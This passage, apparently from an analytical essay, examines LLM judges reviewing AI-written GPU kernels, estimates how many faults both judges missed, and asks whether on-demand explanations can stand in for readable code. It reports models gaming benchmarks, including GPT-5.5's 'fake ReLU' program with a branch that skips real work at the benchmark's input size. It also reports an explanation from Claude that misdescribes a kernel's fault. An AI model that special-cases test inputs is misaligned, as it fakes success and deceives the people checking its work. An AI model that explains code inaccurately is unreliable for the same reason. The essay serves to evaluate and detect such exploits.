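People then reviewed the six that both judges had flagged and confirmed four. Two of these were the hinge loss that multiplied by rows and the cumulative product that stopped at zero. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash had to divide a vector by its length. The vector consisted of 32 pieces, each of length 1, so the kernel divided by √32, which is correct unless one of the pieces is all zeros. The fourth was a recurrent network that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had started from zeros instead of random numbers, so Claude had flagged its own kernel. The change made almost no difference after 512 steps and saved about 2% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues call the case borderline.

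The two flagged cases that people cleared had fixed-length loops, which the benchmark allows. Both judges flagged them because their shared prompt required correct results for arbitrary inputs, "not just the specific shapes" in the test. Two judges with the same instructions can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Agreement between the judges also shows little about the faults they missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the six shared flags that their hidden tests catch the vast majority of exploits that depend on the test inputs. But they describe the eight kernels flagged only by Claude as incorrect simplifications that stayed within the tolerance. If so, Claude alone found twice as many wrong kernels as both judges agreed on. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 extra flags concerned NaN and other edge cases, which matter to some users. Requiring agreement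 is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but the number of shared flags doesn't measure the number of faults.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many animals two separate surveys both missed. If every flag were right and the judges' misses were independent, the estimate for these kernels would be

```
missed by both = (only Claude * only GPT-5.5) / both
               = (8 * 34) / 6  ≈  45
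```

Neither assumption holds. False alarms make the estimate too high, and judges missing the same faults makes it too low, so the true number could be close to zero or well above 45. Reading a random sample of the 405 approved kernels would give a better estimate. If a careful reader found no faults in 60 of them, the share of faulty kernels would probably be below 5%, or fewer than about 20 of the 405. Researchers could also plant known faults and count how many each judge misses.

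### Is an explanation on demand enough?

Explanations on demand have advantages over readable code. They don't slow the program down, and they can answer a particular reader's questions. They are also based on the current code, whereas a comment may describe an older version.

But a convincing explanation can be wrong even when the verdict it supports is defensible. The cumulative product kernel works like this for each row:

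```
product = 1
for each x in the row:
    product = product * x
    store product
    if product == 0: stop    # the rest of the output is already zero
```

The kernel gives wrong results when an infinity or NaN follows a zero. For the row 0, ∞, it stores 0, 0, while PyTorch returns 0, NaN. GPT-5.5 correctly identified this problem. Claude's explanation was that the kernel would leave incorrect zeros at the end of a row with values of 1 or more. This is wrong because the loop stops only at zero. For the row 2, 3, 4, the kernel correctly stores 2, 6, 24. An engineer who relied on Claude's explanation would try to repair a fault that doesn't exist.

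An explanation may also describe what the programmer intended instead of what the code does. In the 300-line matrix multiplication with a missing barrier, almost every line fits the standard algorithm, so a model that recognises the algorithm might describe the barrier as if it were there. Misleading comments make this more likely, as in Sakana's diagonal-matrix kernel, which had a comment incorrectly stating that it wrote only inside the matrix. The agent in *AI as a Compiler* followed the code when a kernel's name and comments disagreed with it, but that was a single test. A model explaining a kernel it wrote may also repeat its original misunderstanding.

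A defender of unreadable code can reply that explanations should consist of claims that a computer can test. For a matrix multiplication kernel, they might look like this:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| It multiplies A by B | Compare it with the reference, or prove the two equivalent |
| The second barrier protects the slab in shared memory | Delete the barrier and run a race checker |
| Rows 132 numbers wide prevent bank conflicts on writing | Change 132 to 128 and count the conflicts |
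| It is correct only if the width is a multiple of 128 | Run it with a width of 100 |

This reply is largely right, because a wrong claim about the code would fail a test, just as a wrong kernel does, and nobody would have to trust the model that wrote the claim. LARK already works this way. Its agents sometimes report faults in a correct kernel, but only Lean's checker can accept or reject a proof.

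Testing each claim in an explanation doesn't reveal what the explanation leaves out, though. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU program contained a real ReLU kernel that handled negative numbers correctly. An explanation of that kernel could pass every test and still omit the `if` statement that skipped the kernel for the benchmark's input size. Such omissions are easier to detect in reconstructed source, because leaving out the branch changes what the program does, and comparing the two programs at that input size would show the difference.

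For other explanations, a company could require a stated purpose for every branch and barrier, and a simple program could check that none is missing. A person would still have to decide whether the purposes make sense, but a purpose such as "return the input unchanged if it has exactly this shape" would be hard to overlook. The tests should run before the kernel goes into production, since an engineer won't have time during an outage to check whether an explanation is true.
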